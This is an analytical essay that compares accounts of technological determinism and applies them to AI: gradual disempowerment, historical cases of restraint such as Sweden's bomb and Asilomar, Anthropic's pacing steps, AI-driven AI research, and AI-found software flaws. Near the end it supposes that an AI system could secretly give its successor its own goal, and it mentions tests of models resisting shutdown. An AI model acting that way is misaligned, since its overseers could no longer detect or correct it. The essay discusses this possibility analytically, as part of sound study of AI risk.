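*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of argument from companies to the rest of society. As Jedlička summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), AI systems become more capable than human experts in one field after another. In the economy, they take over people's jobs and then the decision-making. AI-generated material comes to shape the culture, and the state becomes an efficient bureaucracy without democratic participation. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests without any machine seizing power, and the change is effectively irreversible.

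Apart from the machines, this account is almost the same as Ellul's. In both, the loss of control is spread across society and happens through ordinary decisions that make sense at the time. Ellul also noticed that technical organisations remove people where they can, because people make mistakes, and train the rest to behave more predictably.

Gradual disempowerment differs from Ellul's account mainly in requiring AI to replace people. In Ellul's society, technique depends on people as workers and consumers, so schools and entertainment adapt them to this role. In the disempowered society, the economy and the state can function without them.

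If all the drivers, nurses and electricians in Ellul's society went on strike, everything would halt within days. They have the power to change things but have learned not to use it. If machines did all those jobs, people would lose that power, because a strike would no longer disrupt anything. Governments have also listened to citizens partly because they needed their taxes and military service. A government that got its revenue from automated companies and its security from machines would have less reason to listen, even if it still held elections.

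The two accounts also lead to different predictions. The loss of control Ellul describes had already happened before useful AI systems existed. If AI progress stopped tomorrow, his complaint would stand, but the case for gradual disempowerment would be much weaker. A society could also avoid Ellul's criticism and still be at risk. If its citizens debated every technology and chose AI because they wanted more time with their families, they would have chosen their own ends, but they might still find twenty years later that nobody needed to consult them.

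### Where is the resistance?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, examines Kulveit's account and a similar one by Kasirzadeh (2025), in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He says that feedback in both scenarios always makes matters worse, and that people lose their jobs and influence without doing much about it. He finds this implausible because disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites to the English farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s.

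He expects something similar with AI. Some people will depend on the AI industry for their living and defend it, while others will lose their work or independence and oppose it. The opponents may be well placed to organise, since many will be skilled professionals. Countries will also diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it.

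Jedlička adds that people may act before the technology arrives. He calls a sudden social change of this kind a "social singularity", after the "technological singularity", a supposed point at which AI progress transforms everything. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. A prediction that AI will take control could instead prove false because it frightened enough people into stopping AI development.

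He calls the scenarios technologically deterministic, which is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, because he quotes them as extrapolating from current trends "and incentives", and incentives are social. His complaint that the scenarios leave out conflict is stronger. A similar objection applies to Ellul's claim that the technical system can't correct itself, since in both accounts people are present everywhere but never object.

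Kulveit and colleagues could reply that resistance needs leverage, which people would lose. In February 1917 soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep firing at crowds and joined them, and the Tsar abdicated within days. Machines given the same orders might not refuse. Jedlička reports that Kulveit and colleagues expect an AI-assisted security service to hold off a revolution. This is better seen as a reason why conflict might fail than, as he treats it, a sign that they have neglected conflict. The historical cases don't help him much either, since he admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

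He also concedes that a failed revolt might strengthen the people it was aimed at, and that a very advanced AI might foresee unrest and steer it. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before an uprising, which might then come too late.

However, this reply works only for the later stages. AI can't replace everyone at once, so for years people could see what was happening and still vote and strike. Defenders of the gradual scenarios need to explain why people wouldn't use these powers to resist. The losses might come to one profession at a time, with each profession too small to win alone. Translators might protest while accountants enjoyed cheap translations, and a few years later the accountants might lose their own jobs. Ellul would add that most people would like what they were getting. His account of how people adapt to technique could supply the explanation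 that Jedlička finds missing, but only if comfort and habit outweigh the fear of losing a livelihood.

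## Can societies refuse or slow a technology?

Fear of losing a livelihood may lead people to resist AI, as Jedlička expects, but their resistance could fail. The four accounts differ on when refusal can work.

Ellul expected refusals to stay marginal. A family might give up its car, or a government might block a technique for some years, but neither would change the general direction of technology. Winner thought people could redesign a technology, preferably before they came to depend on it. If the argument from competition is right, a company or state will hold back only when it loses little by doing so or when its rivals also hold back. The argument from instrumental convergence applies to this question only once there are agents capable enough to resist the people who want to stop them.

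Ellul could dismiss a successful refusal as a temporary obstacle, but he made one claim that is specific enough to check.

### The reactor and the bomb

Ellul claimed that nuclear research had to produce the atomic bomb before nuclear power, because he thought a bomb was the simplest use of atomic energy. In his view, a society that wanted nuclear power had to accept the bomb too.

Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, more than two years before the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. More than twenty countries, including Canada, Japan and Spain, now run nuclear power stations without having nuclear weapons.

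The best defence of Ellul is that his claim was about civilisation as a whole, not each country. Fermi's reactor ran at half a watt on its first day, and the American government paid for it because larger reactors could make plutonium for bombs. No reactor supplied a power grid until 1954, the year Ellul's book came out. Canada, Japan and Spain then benefited from research that bomb programmes had paid for. On this reading, some country had to build the first bomb, even though no other country had to build one.

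This makes Ellul right that bombs came before power stations, but it doesn't show that they had to. The American programme began with fear of a rival. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) recounts how Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard. It warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling the uranium it controlled. The letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, but Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb. In a peaceful decade, governments might have paid for power stations first. The case therefore favours the argument from competition fairly strongly over Ellul's, though it is only one case.

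Ellul's idea that techniques form a whole fits the facts better. Reactors produce plutonium, so a country with a reactor is closer to having a bomb. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But most countries with reactors have never built a bomb.

### Bicycles and chariots

Constructivists would not be surprised that countries used the same science differently. In a well-known 1984 article, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied the early bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled model because it was fast and a little dangerous, while women in long skirts and older riders considered the danger a fault to correct. Pinch and Bijker concluded that there was no single best bicycle for engineers to discover, because the groups disagreed about what a bicycle was for.

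This is a good answer to Ellul's comparison of technical choice with seeing that 4 is greater than 3. But their story of the air-filled tyre supports the argument from competition. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at it until riders who used it began to win. By the end of the 1890s almost everyone rode a bicycle with air tyres and two wheels of similar size. People had disagreed about what a bicycle was for, but races gave them results they could all compare.

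The historian Thomas Misa noticed in the 1980s that scholars who study single firms tend to find that people make choices about technology, while those who study whole centuries tend to find that machines drive events. Dafoe's theory explains how both can be right. Misa advised studying the levels in between, namely industries, professional bodies and regulators. An agreement to slow AI would have to come from there, because a single engineer can't make one and nobody can sign on behalf of civilisation as a whole.

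In *War and Technology*, the military historian Roland (2009) borrows the historian Lynn White's image of a new technology opening a door that people may or may not go through. He calls technology "a possibility, not an imperative". Between the world wars, for example, Britain and the United States built long-range bombers, while the main powers of continental Europe concentrated on fighters to protect their armies. These countries had much the same knowledge of aircraft, but they made different choices because they had different neighbours.

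Roland's other main example, the chariot, supports his argument less well. Chariots dominated warfare in the Middle East for centuries, and about 5,000 of them fought at Kadesh in 1275 BCE. A hundred years later they had lost their importance, for reasons that historians still dispute. Roland concludes that the power of the chariot only looked inevitable. Yet he also writes that states in the region either adopted chariots or dropped out of wars with other states. A king could refuse to adopt them, but he risked losing his kingdom. The chariot's later decline shows that a dominant weapon can lose its place, but it came too late to help states that faced chariots in 1400 BCE.

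He also admits that the people who introduce a technology and those who adopt it can form a self-sustaining system, and that they may end up with results they never wanted. Winner would agree with almost all of this.

### The claim that AI's course is fixed

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take the opposite view in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate all work, and their essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They argue that AI that fully replaces workers is coming whatever anyone decides, because it will be more useful than AI that assists them.

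Part of their evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found the same way to smelt aluminium. Like the telephone, this case shows that one inventor can replace another, but both men lived in industrial countries with buyers for cheap metal.

They also argue that isolated societies develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been separate from Europe for over 10,000 years, but they too had irrigation, currency and a professional army.

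Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected counterexamples in a series of essays. In *No True Scotland* (2026), he mentions Cahokia, a powerful and hierarchical society in North America that had no writing. He points out that if people count only societies with certain technologies as civilisations, they will inevitably find that all civilisations have them. The Incas' very large empire, which had no wheeled transport, is another awkward case for Barnett and colleagues, who list the wheel among the things that distant civilisations developed independently.

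The obvious objection is that we can learn little about industrial societies from premodern ones. Maas quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner, who thought that capitalism acts as an "economic force field", so that technical change followed a much clearer path in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. Maas answers that historians still disagree about whether coal, population, printing or something else caused the industrial revolution, so they can't say which earlier societies are relevant to it. He adds that slow change helps researchers, because the effects of one invention have time to appear before the next arrives.

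Maas is right that a society's age is a poor reason to ignore it. However, Heilbroner's point is about pressure, and it holds despite the disagreement over coal and printing. Cahokia could do without writing partly because no neighbour used writing against it. Its example shows that a complex society can work in more than one way, but not that a company could do without AI while its competitors used it. The amount of rivalry a society faced would be a better test of relevance, and by that test the chariot kingdoms are more relevant to AI than some modern cases.

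### When restraint has worked

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have held back some technologies. They say Americans could nearly stop building nuclear power stations because coal and gas can supply electricity instead, and that people have given up little so far by banning human cloning because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. But when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", they expect that efforts to prevent it will fail. Their examples of failure include Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

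They use nuclear weapons as their main example of a technology with no substitute, and stress that many countries built them. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s.

Sweden was one of the countries he had reason to worry about. Its defence researchers began studying atomic weapons in 1945, and by the late 1950s the head of its armed forces wanted them. Sweden had uranium and a reactor programme, and it faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and their women's organisation campaigned against the bomb. The government kept postponing the decision and allowed only limited research. In 1968 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons.

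Rivalry was strong in this case, but diplomacy weakened its effect. Sweden's neighbours were giving up the bomb too, and Swedish leaders had reason to hope that the United States would help them if the Soviet Union attacked. The bomb would also have taken money from the rest of the armed forces. Barnett and colleagues could say that American protection was a substitute for a Swedish bomb. Their rule would then still hold, but it would also mean that governments can create substitutes by making alliances.

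Biologists managed a shorter pause. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms until someone had assessed the dangers. Researchers appear to have complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, which American officials later relaxed as the feared accidents did not happen. The scientists competed fiercely to publish first, but the pause applied to all of them, it was short, and the agencies that paid for the research could enforce the rules. Ellul could point out that the research went ahead in the end, though Berg had asked only for a temporary pause.

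The attempt to abolish biological weapons went much worse. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. The United States lost little by this, because it had nuclear weapons and its generals did not find biological weapons very useful. The Soviet Union then helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, signed it and secretly expanded its own programme. An accidental release of anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people in 1979, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The Soviet Union could cheat for years because the Convention had no inspections.

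The three cases fit the argument from competition well. Sweden and the biologists held back together with their rivals, and the United States gave up a weapon it could easily do without. The agreement failed where nobody could check compliance. Other cases that look worse for the argument would be easy to find, so these three support it only moderately. They are stronger evidence against Ellul, because Sweden's refusal was not marginal and has lasted for over half a century in a rich industrial country.

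Drago makes a similar reply to Barnett and colleagues in *Technocalvinism*. He argues that people have steered technology before, and can again, by developing some kinds sooner than others. The order matters a great deal for AI safety. If a reliable way to control powerful AI arrives five years before the AI does, the result may be very different than if it arrives five years after, even though both are eventually developed. Barnett and colleagues accept that delay is possible, but claim that technologies will come in roughly the same order whatever people choose. They offer much less evidence for that claim.

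Kulveit, who led the paper on gradual disempowerment, objects to the claim that societies cannot refuse a technology because it treats humanity's poor coordination as permanent. A civilisation able to act on shared intentions could choose among technologies. That is true, but it doesn't show that humanity will become such a civilisation in time.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories think the world may need more time, but say that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

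Ellul thought that people inside the technical system would mostly lose the wish to stop it. Over a thousand of them have signed a statement that they want the option of stopping it, and they name rivalry as the obstacle. This is strong evidence for the argument from competition against Ellul. He might reply that they are asking for "technical and governance tools", and so for more technique.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, shares their worry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for slower progress in AI capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legislation and some voluntary steps. He still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

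Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

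Amodei calls a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagree. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in their model the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though they think this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the later training run can start with better methods.

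The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay AI that can do all AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants in law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

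Amodei and Lifland can't both be right if they are measuring the same thing. If the delay puts off new capabilities by three days, Anthropic loses only about three days of its lead. The delay might still cost more in sales, because customers get the next model later. But Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors don't seem to have expected a heavy loss. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on later stages anyway.

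The argument from competition predicts that a company will give up little when its rivals have promised nothing, so the delay supports it, but only moderately. Ellul would also expect a marginal refusal, and three days is certainly marginal. The reassigned staff are harder to explain on either account, since Anthropic could have used those people to compete with its rivals. The six weeks may also be worth more than the forecast suggests, because Anthropic wants the time partly to protect the model from theft, and engineers can spend all six weeks on that security work.

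The mathematician Häggström (2026) is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50. He now thinks the offer is closer to 85, and that the driver should stop.

Amodei hopes that other companies will copy such steps. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives recruitment as an example. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. This is a useful correction to the race model, in which precautions only slow a team down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruitment story but replies that a company that races to set a good example also makes the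 others race.

### Agreements between rivals

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after earlier temporary changes of pace at Anthropic that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that. By Amodei's figures, an agreement among American companies alone could allow 6 to 12 months of slower progress before Chinese developers, at their present pace, caught up. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause first, to show that it is serious, and then try to negotiate with China.

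The American companies have agreed to far less. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

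The accord fits the argument from competition, because the companies agreed to things that don't have to slow any of them down. But it is weak evidence, since a government that wanted fast progress would be unlikely to have asked for more even if the companies had been willing. The audits could matter later. The Biological Weapons Convention failed because it had no inspections, and companies used to auditors could more easily prove that they were keeping a stricter agreement.

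Governments have also moved slowly on weapons that choose their own targets. Expert talks under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began in Geneva in 2014 and went on for over a decade without producing a treaty. Governments have long disagreed about whether any rules should be binding. We would expect slow progress where rivals see a military advantage, but Ellul would also have expected years of talks while engineers carried on. The talks slightly favour Winner over both Ellul and the argument from competition, because governments debated a technology as they would a law. How much the talks support his view depends on whether governments agree on rules before their armies rely on the weapons.

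### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic has made much larger commitments in the other direction. It had promised to spend $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, mostly for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). A week later, an amended filing raised the total to $900.9 billion, with some payments stretching to 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

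Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion in a year, before paying staff and other expenses. It therefore has to keep growing, which will be difficult without new models that customers want.

These commitments are good evidence for Winner because they work like his technological imperative and will bind even managers who had no part in signing them. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He may mean it, but each new contract makes the promise more expensive to keep. Competition probably explains why the company signed so early, since a rival could otherwise have taken the same chips and electricity. The spending supports Ellul's account less, because almost any amount would fit it.

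The company still has some freedom to change course. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the earlier total, almost a quarter, depends on conditions or can be cancelled. Anthropic has also promised only to pay for computing, which leaves it free to decide how to use it. It could run its existing models on the same machines and use the remaining capacity for safety research, as long as customers kept paying for those models while rivals offered better ones.

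## Two recent cases that the four accounts explain differently

Anthropic's contracts for computing power fit both Winner's technological imperative and the argument from competition. Many facts about AI fit two or more of the accounts, so a good fit does little to show which account is right. Comparing how much each account explains is more useful.

### What a good explanation does

An account explains more if it names a mechanism, if it lets us predict when the effect will be strong or weak, and if some observation would count against it. For example, "Mould grows from spores in the air, and grows faster in warm, damp places" explains more than "Bread goes off in the end", which fits every mouldy loaf but gives no reason for the mould. The first statement gives a cause and implies that bread will keep in a freezer, and we would have to doubt it if frozen loaves went mouldy as quickly as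 the rest.

None of the writers compared here proposed these standards, and the judgements that follow are this reference's own. Ellul described *The Technological Society* as an account of what would happen if nothing intervened. That is a prediction, so it can be tested as one, even though Ellul might object that testing a theory by its predictions is one more technical habit.

### AI systems take over AI research

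AI companies increasingly use their systems to build the next ones. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. That length was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the length doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

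The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The companies also publish figures for code:

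- **Anthropic.** Its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its main software in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.
- **Google.** AI generated 75 per cent of new code in April 2026, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, and engineers had to approve it, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes.
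- **OpenAI.** The company's president gave a similar share in April, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, but he included code that models had only helped to write.

Writing code is only part of research. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, September 2026). The same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction (*Research acceleration*, 2026). People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

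METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the uncertainty is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

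### Technique producing technique

A method for finding better methods is a strong example of what Ellul called self-augmentation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) further supports his account. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. Progress that comes from earlier discoveries looks more like what Ellul described than progress that comes mainly from buying more computers, which would depend on whoever paid for them.

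But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. So a discovery still depends on someone paying for the experiments.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its Anthropic study, has estimated how much AI must be contributing. Round numbers can illustrate her argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Suppose that half of normal progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress can double only if the contribution from algorithms triples (½ + 1½ = 2). Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of each, so tripling output without more computing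 power for experiments takes nine times as much work.

Cotra's own range is 4 to 9 times at the start of the speed-up. She thinks the figure may now be about 10, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and the remaining ones take more work. Anthropic's staff informally estimate it at about 12.

This is a problem for Ellul's law that technical progress tends to be geometric. On Cotra's account, each discovery makes the next one possible but also harder, so AI has to help researchers more and more just to maintain the new pace. She thinks progress could still accelerate very quickly, but only if AI improves faster than the discoveries get harder, and we can't tell from Ellul's theory whether it will.

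### What the companies ask of their research

Winner would look at which research questions people choose once AI does much of the work. AI systems learn fastest where a computer can mark the answers. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that show faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where automatic marking is easy. The models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. However, METR now puts newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, just above its standard for such tasks.

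The same unevenness appears inside OpenAI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. A manager with such agents might start to prefer research made up of many small, checkable steps. If the manager then came to think this kind of research was the most important, that would be a clear case of reverse adaptation.

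There is little sign yet that people's aims have adapted to the machines. OpenAI warns that its counts of code and experiments probably overstate how much research as a whole is speeding up. METR added tasks that need judgement to its tests, even though these tasks are harder to mark. People whose aims had already adapted would be unlikely to do either.

Winner's theory suggests watching for a gap between benchmark estimates and what AI agents can do on a company's own work. OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff gave them, so the task length at which they succeed about half the time is closer to 3 hours than to METR's estimate of 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at a success rate of 80 per cent. He finds that estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times the task length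 OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times the length Google measured on its own.

That gap might close because the agents improve, or because staff start giving them tasks that suit them better. OpenAI could find out which by keeping a sample of this year's assignments and giving it to next year's agents. If those agents did much better on new assignments than on the saved ones, the work would have changed to suit the machines.

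### Firms that can't afford to abstain

The argument from competition easily explains why all three companies use AI in their research, since a company that refused to would fall behind its rivals. But a company with no rivals would also want its researchers to work faster, so the similar figures for AI-written code are weak evidence of a race.

The redactions in METR's report are better evidence. Anthropic said they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company that cared only about safety might also hide such information, to keep the whole field from speeding up. Either way, Anthropic makes its decisions with its rivals in mind.

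The companies are also looking for ways to slow down together. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A company would not cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures, but noted that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore make its models much more capable while staying within the limit. As in the race model, a promise to keep to such limits has little effect unless rivals can check it.

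### Where instrumental convergence comes in

The argument from instrumental convergence isn't needed to explain any of these figures. The agents do research because people tell them to. Tests of whether models resist shutdown have had mixed results.

An AI system that had a lasting goal of its own and worked on its successor would have a reason to give the successor the same goal, and perhaps to hide that it had done so. The share of code it wrote and the length of its tasks would look the same whether or not it did this, so neither measurement would reveal it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes measuring how well people oversee the agents' actions, which would be more useful here.

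### Would research speed up without more spending?

The best way to distinguish Ellul's account from the argument from competition would be to give a laboratory better AI systems but no extra computing power, and see whether its research still sped up. If it did, new techniques would be producing further techniques without more money. If it didn't, the speed of progress would depend on how much companies chose to spend, and rivalry is a good explanation of why they spend so much.

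Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, but researchers have tried to estimate the answer. METR attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50 per cent. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that this extra computing power explains much of the acceleration.

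He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and their computing power stays the same, progress is about 2.1 times as fast. If the company also buys four times as much computing power, progress is four times as fast, so AI alone accounts for only part of that increase.

Ellul could reply that the company bought the extra computing power because AI had made it more useful, so technique led to the spending too. That is fair, but someone still had to raise the money and decide to spend it. A government could limit that spending without preventing anyone from having ideas, and Tadepalli thinks his estimate favours such limits. If he is right, outsiders have more influence over the pace of AI research than Ellul's account suggests.

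### AI finds software flaws faster than people fix them

Public catalogues list known security flaws in software. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws in 2026 by 13 November. Another count was slightly lower, but both were about twice the 48,150 recorded in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher credits AI-assisted searches with "a majority of what we're seeing".

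People fix the flaws much more slowly. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the ones its AI finds. In a critical review that Infosecurity Magazine reported in November, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 per cent of the total was marked as fixed. Some of the others were probably recent, and a maintainer may fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger, so the true share could be higher.

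VulnCheck estimates that attackers use about 1.4 per cent of all these flaws and says the share has stayed steady. At that rate, they would use about 670 of the flaws in the 2025 total and about 1,400 of 100,222, so the number they use doubles along with the total.

Google's researchers count flaws differently and get much smaller numbers, but their count has also risen. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they found 141 flaws that people had both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026 (about 18 a month), compared with 127 in all of 2025 (about 11 a month).

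### A chain of problems or a contest?

Ellul would recognise the pattern of technical solutions creating problems that call for more technology. People wrote software to solve their problems, the software had flaws, and other people built AI systems to find those flaws. Maintainers now have more reports than they can handle, so they will probably need AI to sort the reports and write the fixes.

The repairs also cause trouble, because a published repair shows where the flaw was and many users take weeks to install it. According to Greig, Google's researchers think attackers are using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program so they can attack people who haven't updated. Solving a problem for some users thus creates one for others, much as Ellul would expect.

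But most security flaws, such as a password system that a clever stranger could get around, are harmless unless someone wants to exploit them. The chain of problems is real, but in this case it would mostly stop if nobody attacked. Ellul's example of mass entertainment doesn't depend on rivalry, because work on an assembly line is dull whether or not the factory has enemies.

The contest is closer to Dafoe's military competition than to the race model. Two AI companies in a race might both be glad to slow down, but a bank and the criminals who want to rob it have no such common interest, so an agreement wouldn't help. If the bank stopped looking for flaws, the criminals would have an easier time.

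AI seems to have helped defenders more at first. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quoted a VulnCheck researcher who thought AI was helping people who look for flaws more than those who exploit them. The attacks on users who are slow to update suggest that this may not last.

Winner explains why people put up with faulty software. Hospitals and power companies depend on it and can't switch it off while they wait for repairs. They also have to accept whatever maintenance it requires, including constant updates. Ellul's claim that techniques depend on one another would also lead us to expect this, but Winner is more precise about when it happens. A small shop that could use a paper ledger for a week has much less need to put up with faulty software than a hospital does.

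The argument from instrumental convergence again isn't needed to explain the figures, because people asked the AI systems to look for flaws. It does give people another reason to fix the flaws, since an AI system could also gain more resources by exploiting any that remain open.

### Which flaws do people fix first?

Maintainers can't fix every flaw, so which ones they fix could help distinguish three of the accounts. If Ellul is right about automatism, maintainers with an AI system that repairs flaws cheaply should use it on every flaw it can handle, including those nobody would attack. If the contest with attackers drives their work, they should start with the flaws that attackers use. If Winner is right about reverse adaptation, they should start with the flaws their measurements rank highest, even if attackers ignore them.

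The usual measurement is a severity score from 0 to 10, which estimates how much harm a flaw could do. Abdullahi (2026) argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that security teams also need to know what attackers are doing and how much an attack would harm their own business. Cornelißen likewise advises teams to go by risk instead of score.

This advice would be unnecessary if every team already followed it, so it is mild evidence for Winner. But it also shows that people in the field can distinguish a high score from a real danger, so their aims haven't adapted completely. A proper test would compare how quickly people fix flaws that have the same score but attract different numbers of attacks. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for the flaws AI found in 2026.

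### The accounts against the three standards

The argument from competition does best by these standards because it gives the clearest conditions. It implies that developers will take more risks when their rivals are close behind and nobody can verify that an agreement is being kept, and we could doubt it if developers took just as many risks without rivals. It explains less well why progress is fastest where computers can check the answers, since companies would presumably like an advantage in every kind of research.

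AI research is a good example of the mechanism Ellul describes. But he expects the same thing in every field, so he can't explain why agents improve faster at mathematics than at designing tests. His account is also hard to test unless we read automatism as a trend.

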